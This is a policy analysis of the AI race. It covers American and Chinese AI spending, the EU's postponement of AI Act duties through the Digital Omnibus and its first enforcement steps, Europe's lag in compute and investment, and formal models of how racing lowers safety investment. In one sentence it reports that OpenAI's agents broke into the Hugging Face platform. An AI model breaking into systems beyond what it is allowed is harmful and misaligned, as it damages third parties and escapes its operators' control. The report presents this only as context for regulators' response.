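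Domestic price competition probably affects AI spending too, but whether it raises or lowers it is unclear. Cheap or free AI services attract users, who need more compute, but low prices leave companies less money to buy it. Alibaba's division for AI models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, on revenue of 4.4 billion. The company blamed heavier investment and the cost of running its Qwen app. CSIS points to electric cars as a discouraging precedent. Subsidised Chinese companies also compete fiercely in that industry, and its total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

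No econometric study seems to separate these causes in either country. Jin and colleagues' study of the export controls measured copies of code, not spending. Spending would be difficult to study because there are only about fifteen quarters of data since ChatGPT appeared, for a handful of companies whose spending has mostly risen together. A researcher could instead look at companies' share prices on the day of a surprise, such as the release of R1, but that would measure investors' expectations rather than what the companies went on to build.

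### Who tries to outdo whom

Release dates suggest which competitors a developer is watching. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude. In May 2024 it presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Chinese companies have also released models close together. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's V3. A developer can bring forward an announcement much more easily than it can build a data centre, so these dates are evidence of rivalry over attention and customers, and only indirectly of rivalry in spending. Some of them may be coincidences.

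The lead has also passed between American and Chinese models. Quartz, summarising the AI Index, reports that R1 briefly matched the best American models in February 2025 and that the margin has swung back and forth since. By March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese competitor by 2.7 percentage points. If American companies set their budgets by China's position, they would be expected to increase spending faster when the gap closed and more slowly when it widened. The annual totals show no sign of this pattern, as they rose steeply throughout.

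Chinese developers seem to pay more attention to American models than American developers pay to Chinese ones. JPMorganChase notes that some people in China describe Anthropic's Mythos as a "reverse DeepSeek", meaning an American model that shocked China. Together with the demand that AWP describes, this imbalance resembles the one-sided case in Richardson's model, in which effort does not spiral upwards. American companies would still spend very heavily, because they are reacting to one another.

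### What governments contribute

Direct government funding is too small to explain American AI spending. The $20.4 billion that the federal government committed to AI contracts and grants over twelve years is about a tenth of what the four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026. Even Stargate, which JPMorganChase lists among the government's measures to speed up AI, is a private joint venture, though it was announced at the White House.

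A government can raise spending without paying for it, however. A data centre needs land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and a company cannot build one without them, however much cash it has. JPMorganChase points to easier energy permits and executive orders that reduce regulation as the main forms of American support. When capacity is late, as it was for Microsoft this year, a faster permit could be worth more than a subsidy. This is the best argument that the US government influences AI spending. Officials often justify such measures by pointing to China, so the rivalry between states has a real, though indirect, effect on what companies build, but it does less to explain why they want to build.

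The Chinese state is more directly involved. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, against 41 in all of North America. However, the count does not reflect their size, and private companies own most of the world's large clusters. China announced its $138 billion venture fund on 6 March 2025, six weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek's success may have encouraged the decision. But the fund also covers other technologies, and its total equals about two months of the four American companies' current spending.

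Investors may also believe that neither government will let its AI companies fall behind. If so, they would take more risk and accept lower returns. This belief would matter more now than a year ago because the four American companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, has fallen from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. The American government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and CSIS sees this as a sign that Washington likes to pick winning companies.

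Share prices do not suggest that investors feel well protected. Meta's fell 6 per cent in April after the company raised its spending forecast. By November 2026, Alibaba's had fallen about 40 per cent for the year, partly because investors worried about how much it was spending on AI. CSIS finds that investors tend to undervalue Chinese companies with state subsidies because they cannot tell how long the support will last. About a third of the subsidised industries lose their subsidies after one year.

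## Has the European Union put competitiveness ahead of AI regulation?

No European AI developer spends on the scale of Google or Alibaba, so the EU influences frontier AI mainly through the rules for selling in its large market. On 27 July 2026, an amending law postponed many of the AI Act's duties, six days before they were due to apply. European politicians defended the change as help for companies, and critics called it a retreat. But the rules for the most capable models, which matter most to a race in frontier AI, were not delayed.

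### From the AI Act to the Omnibus

The AI Act sets different rules for different uses of AI. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. It classes a system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, lending or policing, or if it affects safety in a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Transparency rules require providers to make sure users know that a chatbot is a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whatever people use them for.

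The political mood changed soon after the Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology. Most of his remedies concerned investment, energy and the single market, but he also criticised how burdensome EU technology law was, including the AI Act. In January 2025 the Commission used his analysis as the basis for a programme called the Competitiveness Compass, and promised to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least a quarter.

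The following month, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The proposal had already stalled before Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris the same week, so his speech can hardly have caused the withdrawal. The EU had also updated its general law on defective products in 2024 to cover software, which gave victims some of the protection the directive would have provided.

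In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected it to save €5 billion by 2029. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend about that much on capital investment every three days in 2026. Lawmakers dealt with the AI part first because the August 2026 deadline was approaching, and left the data-protection part for later.

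### What the Omnibus changed

The main dates in the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compare with the old ones as follows.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
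| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for breaking those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The postponement of the high-risk duties could have effects well beyond 2028, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. For example, if a company starts selling a CV-sorting program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private employers for years without meeting the duties. Under the old timetable, the program would have had to comply from its first day. Most software changes often enough to limit this exemption, but the AI in a lift might not. Providers of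 systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also permanently lightens some duties. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Small and medium-sized companies, and "small mid-caps" that have just outgrown that category, can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The Commission can lift overlapping duties in the AI Act where product-safety law already gives equal protection.

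The largest exemption is for machinery. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Parliament and the Council added this exemption during the negotiations. The Commission had proposed amending only the AI Act and an aviation law, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a dispute over regulated products delayed the deal, which negotiators had expected in late April. The protection may end up the same, depending on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

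Other changes go in the opposite direction. The new ban covers apps designed to "undress" people in photographs. It also covers general image generators if users can easily and repeatedly produce such pictures and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Parliament and the Council then added the ban, which the Commission had not proposed, to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act.

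Parliament and the Council also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises AI. It becomes the sole supervisor of most AI products made by the same company as their underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter and seal business premises, demand access to AI systems and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. Many of the companies affected are American. Parliament and the Council also promised the office "adequate resources", but named no sum and left the funding to the ordinary budget process.

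### What happened to the rules for general-purpose models

The Omnibus makes only one change to the chapter on general-purpose AI, and it is procedural. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. Now it only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

The duties are the same as in 2024. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

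These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the original Act gave the Commission no power to punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion.

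Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it complies.

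### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

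The Commission's tone hardened in September. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Asked about such incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers urgently needed to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said the AI Act was "fully enforced". This was an exaggeration, since most of the duties for high-risk systems would not apply for more than a year.

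Accounts published up to early December describe requests and warnings but no fines. A regulator needs information before it can prove a breach, and large investigations usually take longer than four months, so the lack of fines is not yet evidence of timidity. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, the Commission has little time left to show that it is willing to punish a large provider.

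### Why the EU changed course

Officially, the EU postponed the high-risk duties because preparations were late. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, the technical specifications that show them how to comply with a law. Many member states had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU conclude that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs more than was justified.

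This reason fits the pattern of the delays well. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which depended on the missing standards, and left alone the general-purpose rules, which could rely on a code of practice that had been ready since July 2025. But national governments were responsible for the authorities being late, and then, acting through the Council, cited that lateness as a reason for delay. Late standards also cannot explain the permanent changes, such as the lighter training duty or the exemption for machinery, which lawmakers justified by citing innovation, overlapping rules and the burden on smaller companies.

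In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause of both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The companies may have changed the Commission's mind, although the standards also fell further behind schedule in those months. Industry got much of what it wanted on high-risk systems but no delay of the general-purpose rules.

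Some member states also wanted a delay. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany asked for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk rules. Their request came too late to affect the text, but it showed the Commission that the proposal had support among member states, whose votes it needed.

Pressure from Washington explains the text of the Omnibus less well. American complaints have mostly been about rules that bind large American technology companies. In July 2026, for example, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets. If the EU had written the Omnibus to satisfy him, it would probably have weakened the general-purpose rules, which apply to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Instead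 it kept them and gave the AI Office more power over large platforms. American companies benefit from the high-risk delay, but so do European banks, insurers and manufacturers. Washington could have more influence over enforcement, because the Commission can forgo a fine without asking Parliament to change the law.

The EU's most openly stated motive is to catch up with the United States and China, but this aim extends far beyond AI. Since February 2025 the Commission has proposed about a dozen omnibus bills, including ones on defence, energy, chemicals and farming (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). If the EU were mainly afraid of losing a race in frontier AI, it would have started with the rules for frontier models. It seems to be reacting to slow growth across its economy and to American and Chinese success in technology generally.

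Late standards therefore best explain the new dates, and the competitiveness programme best explains the permanent changes. The two explanations overlap, because a Commission that still cared as much about regulation as it did in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, might have issued temporary guidance and kept the August deadline.

### Too little for business, too much for rights groups

Companies that asked for simpler rules are not satisfied. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the whole simplification programme, and many found it slow, costly and complicated. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said that the EU is built to create rules and is poor at removing them. Martynas Barysas of the lobby group BusinessEurope complained of the "inertia" of talks among officials. Companies have a reason to keep complaining while further bills are being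 negotiated, but their objection has some merit, because those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money to meet a deadline that the EU dropped in the final week.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 organisations, thinks the Commission has gone too far. Its policy adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, interviewed in Clubic's *EDRi*, said several of the proposals directly reduce people's protection. She also said the Commission had never really shown that the problems came from the laws rather than from a failure to enforce them. The objection about enforcement is strong for the proposed changes to data-protection law, which has been in force since 2018, but weaker for the high-risk duties, because nobody can know how well they work until they apply.

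The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the other side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they only give Brussels more time. She is largely right about the content of the duties. A company whose hiring software counts as high-risk will have to do nearly the same things in December 2027 as it would have had to do in August 2026.

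But "cosmetic" understates the effect of the delay. For 16 more months, job applicants and borrowers will go without protections the EU had promised them, and some systems sold in that time will stay exempt afterwards. The new ban and the AI Office's new powers are also real changes, though not the ones Raposo wanted. EDRi and Raposo can both be right about the delay, because it can take protection away from the public for a while without making compliance much easier for companies in the end.

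### The unfinished data rules

The data-law part of the Omnibus could matter more to frontier developers than the part already in force, because it affects what they can use to train their models. Member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents this position as a simplification of data-protection, privacy and cybersecurity rules. Talks on a final text could not start until Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The data-law part therefore remained a proposal, and the existing law still applied.

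Under the Council's version, companies could train AI on personal data without asking for consent, as long as they had a "legitimate interest" and people could object. Many companies already claim this right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so the change would partly replace a disputed legal argument with a clearer rule. The Council would also allow, with extra safeguards, some use of sensitive data such as health information to develop AI.

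Governments have rejected some of the Commission's proposals. They would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that they dropped a plan to let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), said the governments' agreement would keep high standards of privacy. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("more AI training, less data protection"), expects the agreement to make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. The agreement is a negotiating position, and Parliament could still change much of it.

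### Is "deregulation" the right word?

"Deregulation" describes some of what the EU has done since 2024. It dropped its AI liability proposal, narrowed the definition of a safety component, reduced duties for smaller companies and took machinery out of most of the AI Act. For high-risk systems as a whole, "postponement" is more accurate. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates for the rules to apply. The Commission had wanted the rules to apply once standards were available, and by those same dates at the latest. Companies now know when they must comply, whether or not the standards are ready.

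The EU has put competitiveness ahead of regulation mainly for companies that build AI into products or use it to make decisions about people. At least in its legislation, it has not done so for companies trying to build the most capable models, so "deregulation" is the wrong word for its treatment of frontier AI. At the start of 2026, these companies could ignore their duties under the AI Act without risking a fine from the Commission, but that had changed by August.

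That could change if the Commission never uses its new powers, or if lawmakers postpone the high-risk duties again. A second delay would be harder to defend than the first, because the EU has had more than a year of extra time to finish the standards and set up the authorities.

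## Does Europe's change of course speed up frontier development?

Besides postponing rules, the EU plans to help pay for European data centres, chips and AI models. Both policies could speed up frontier AI if they produced a strong European developer, made business easier for foreign developers or encouraged other governments to regulate less. There is little sign of any of these effects so far, mainly because Europe is so far behind.

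### Europe's share of models, money and compute

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, gave its president, Ursula von der Leyen, a blueprint for closing Europe's AI gap with the United States and China. According to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* ("Europe wants to close the gap with the US and China"), the blueprint counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 2 from Europe, including the United Kingdom. Europe received 5 to 6 per cent of the world's private AI investment in the previous year and has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. The blueprint forecasts that two American data-centre sites, with a combined 2.4 gigawatts, will have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* puts the American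 share of compute at 80 per cent.

The model count probably understates European research. Google DeepMind is based in London and produces many of Google's best-known models, so a European total of two must leave it out, presumably because Google is American. But Europe's shares of investment and compute are almost as low, and they do not depend on judgments about which models are notable.

Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company that raised about $3.4 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $24 billion. On 6 October it previewed Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms” any open-weight models* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model is far better than any open-weight model from the United States or Europe, a comparison that leaves out China. Mistral claimed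 only that Large 4 could compete with the strongest open models worldwide. It also claimed that the model beat closed frontier models in a few areas, such as locating objects in pictures. On one such test, Large 4 scored 42 per cent against 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips. In early 2025, American developers were already building clusters of 100,000 chips, though of an older generation. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes a larger Mistral site near Paris with 18,000 chips. The company plans to have one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, less than half of what the two American sites should have by the end of 2026. Mistral is following the leading developers rather than setting their pace, though it has done well with very little compute if independent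 tests confirm its claims.

### What the EU has committed

InvestAI, the EU's main investment plan for AI, has a headline figure of €200 billion, but Semafor notes that much of this is repackaged money spread over years. Its gigafactories, up to seven data centres large enough to train advanced models, matter most for frontier AI. According to Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*, the Commission planned in April 2025 to invite proposals by the end of that year, and referred openly to models that might lead to AGI. Bidding did not open until 30 July 2026.

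The programme's headline figure is €30 billion, including €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) finds that only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. This matches the first-phase limits listed in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, which are up to €100 million for each of four medium-sized sites and up to €200 million for each of three large ones. A second phase would add €4 billion from the EU, and equal contributions from member states would bring the public total to €10 billion. Most of this depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have yet to agree. Even the full €30 billion equals about two and a half weeks of the capital expenditure that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

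Bidding has been slow. In October the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because no offers had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing body that runs the programme, moves the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to commit their share. On 5 November EuroHPC JU left the deadline for large sites at 3 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a later extension to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

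Bidders in large tenders often wait until the last moment, so the absence of bids in October does not prove a lack of interest. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists several groups preparing bids, most of them involving telecom companies, though Deutsche Telekom remains wary of the economics. A site must open within 18 months of its contract, so one contracted in mid-2027 should be running by the end of 2028.

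The Commission has several other plans, none of which is yet law or firm spending.

| Plan | Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites, €30 billion | Bidding open, about €1 billion of EU money firm |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | Proposed in June |
| Chips Act 2.0 | Support chip design, speed up permits for factories | Proposed in June |
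| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | More investment in European technology | Proposed in November |
| Industrial AI blueprint | 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030 | Advice, for review in March 2027 |

These plans would not make Europe independent soon. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) notes that the EU produces less than 10 per cent of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. The Commission has therefore signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories.

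In the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission proposes four levels of independence from foreign control for cloud services that public bodies buy. It expects about 90 per cent of public-sector uses to need only the two lowest levels. American-owned providers, which have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, could still qualify for those levels if they met conditions such as keeping the data in the EU.

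The 15 per cent goal for compute is even harder than it looks, because the rest of the world is building too. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the gigafactories together would more than double the EU's AI compute. If global compute quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need twelve times as much as it has now to triple its share. If Europe only doubled its compute, its share would fall by half.

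### Building models or using them

Most of the European effort goes towards using AI. Public money would buy computing time in the gigafactories, much of it for researchers, small companies and public bodies. Developers could use that time to train frontier models, but they wouldn't be required to. One group of bidders wants to spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This layout is more suitable for running existing models than for training a very large one, because chips used for training have to exchange data constantly.

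Six of Snabe's ten initiatives are for particular sectors, such as health, farming and defence. The other four cover models, governance, compute and chips. "In the physical world, models and chips are not enough," he wrote in the blueprint, as The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag* reports. He argues that Europe's engineering knowledge and industrial data give it an advantage there. He told the Financial Times that he preferred specialised industrial models to competing with frontier models whatever it takes, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale* ("Europe can beat the US and China in the industrial AI race"). But in the blueprint he also recommends strengthening Europe's own frontier models for research and cybersecurity, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar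 la IA* (2026).

Snabe may be right about Europe's strengths, but he chairs Siemens, which makes industrial machinery and software and would benefit from this emphasis on factories. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* reports that critics objected to his appointment because Siemens had lobbied to weaken the AI Act, and the European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into it.

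Von der Leyen is more worried about access to frontier models. In Teleborsa's *Von der Leyen riceve il blueprint sull'AI industriale* (2026), she mentions the American restrictions of June 2026 and a Chinese proposal in October for export controls, and warns that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe "at the mercy of others". She concludes that Europe must be able to create frontier technology as well as use it. Here the EU is plainly reacting to the United States and China, but its fear is of losing a supplier, so it could be content with a European model that is merely good enough.

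### Did regulation cause the gap?

European deregulation would do most for frontier development if regulation had been the main thing holding European developers back. Semafor reports a warning from AI policy thinkers who blame overregulation, along with a lack of ambition and distrust of big technology companies. Snabe includes simpler rules among his conditions for progress.

The AI Act is too recent to explain much of the gap. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and most of its high-risk duties have never applied. Some investors may have stayed away in anticipation, because the Commission proposed the law in 2021. The United Kingdom is a rough test of that explanation. It left the EU before the proposal and has no equivalent law, yet Europe's total is no higher than two even with British models included. The GDPR is a more plausible obstacle because it is older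 and the UK kept a similar law after leaving. But Mistral grew under the GDPR, and American companies also have to follow it when they handle Europeans' data.

Lack of money explains more of Europe's lag than regulation does. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU’s AI Power Play*, blames persistent underfunding, separate national markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure. Europe's share of investment is nearly the same as its share of compute, as one would expect if developers buy all the compute they can afford. Europe is also weak across the whole technology industry, including parts that the AI Act barely touches, which is evidence against the objection that strict rules keep investors away. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

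A market divided into 27 countries also makes it harder for a company to grow large enough to finance frontier models. According to Metrology News' *Laying the Groundwork for Industrial AI Leadership in Europe*, the German engineering association VDMA wants a digital single market and a more integrated capital market. Snabe wants common rules for self-driving vehicles. Regulation is part of this problem, but the remedy is often to replace 27 national laws with one European law, which is not deregulation in the usual sense.

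Energy prices are a smaller handicap for AI than for most heavy industry. Mario Draghi's 2024 report put electricity prices for European companies at two to three times the American level. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling. Its electricity costs $960 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2,400 at 20 cents. Over four years the difference is $5,760, or about 14 per cent of the chip's price. This is a good reason to put a data centre where electricity is cheaper, but a well-funded European company could still rent one there.

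Europe has plenty of good AI researchers, including Mistral's founders, who previously worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers tend to go where the chips and salaries are, so weak funding is probably a large part of why they leave, and their departure then widens the gap. Lighter rules may well help European companies use AI, especially where certification is slow, but they are unlikely to produce a frontier developer without more funding.

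### Effects on developers and lawmakers elsewhere

A strong European laboratory would give American and Chinese developers another competitor, but there is no clear evidence that Mistral has changed what either group does. American companies roughly kept to their spending path after DeepSeek released R1, which was a much bigger surprise than Mistral's Large 4. Mistral probably competes most closely with Chinese open-weight models, partly on price. IO+ puts the average price per million tokens (pieces of text) at $3.48 for Large 4 and $3.65 for China's GLM-5.3. Price competition could spur Chinese developers, but it could also leave them with less money for compute. Europe seems to be reacting to two rivals that hardly react to it, which is the one-sided case in Richardson's model.

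Foreign developers selling in Europe have gained little from the changes to the AI Act, which did not alter the rules for general-purpose AI. They may gain indirectly from the delay to the high-risk rules, because until December 2027 a bank can use GPT or Claude to assess loan applicants without meeting them. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra business this brings. According to Adevărul, about one in five European companies uses AI, mainly for drafting texts, marketing and office work. The high-risk rules cover little of this, so the effect is probably small.

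The EU's push for AI adoption may help foreign companies more than the delay does. Hospitals and factories that adopt AI need models, and they will often choose American or Chinese ones if those are better. Much of the money for gigafactories would also go to American chipmakers. Both would give the leading companies more revenue to invest, though European public spending is small compared with what they already spend.

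Europe could also influence lawmakers elsewhere. Csernatoni describes the "Brussels effect", the large influence that EU technology rules have had abroad because of the size of the European market. She warned in May 2025, six months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, that the EU could lose credibility in setting standards for others if it deregulated. The best evidence for her forecast would be a legislature that weakened its own AI bill and gave the European delay as a reason, but clear cases are hard to find. American opponents of regulation were already citing Europe as a bad example before the delay. They can now add that the EU itself had second thoughts, while lawmakers who want rules for frontier models can point out that the EU kept its rules for those models.

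## Why would a race reduce safety investment, according to formal models?

The usual fear about an AI race is that developers will skimp on safety to get ahead. Safety investment means the money, staff, compute and time spent on testing AI models and preventing harm from them. A developer in a hurry could use all of these to build a more capable model instead. Rendall and colleagues argue that a contest to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom in both safety practices and the rules for them. Other researchers have expressed this argument in mathematical models, which show what assumptions the fear depends on but cannot predict what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do.

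### A small race with numbers

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

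A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose s = 0.75, neither can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A team that cut its safety to 0.74 would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.75 to it, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the extra risk in those cases would lower its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, which cancels the gain.

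So two teams accept a 25 per cent chance of a disaster that both want to avoid. If both could commit to full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.375 to 0.5. For n teams, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety).

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for μ = 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
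|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Lower enmity makes losing more bearable, which gives teams less reason to cut safety. Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because it shows teams when taking a risk would benefit them. If all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level, s, at its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses s = 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

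Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. Under these conditions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

### Speed as a danger to everyone

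Armstrong and colleagues leave out time, which safety researchers need as much as money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger grows with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. Each company puts a fixed 5 per cent of its compute into safety and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Racing therefore gives safety researchers less time, even though their share of compute stays the same.

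If a laboratory devotes a share x of its compute to capability research, it needs T(x) months to get through the period:

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

At full speed, the share x₀ is 50 per cent and the period T₀ is 18 months. Gan sets γ so that research capacity doubles every 12 months, because companies keep installing chips. With ε = 0.5, quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research.

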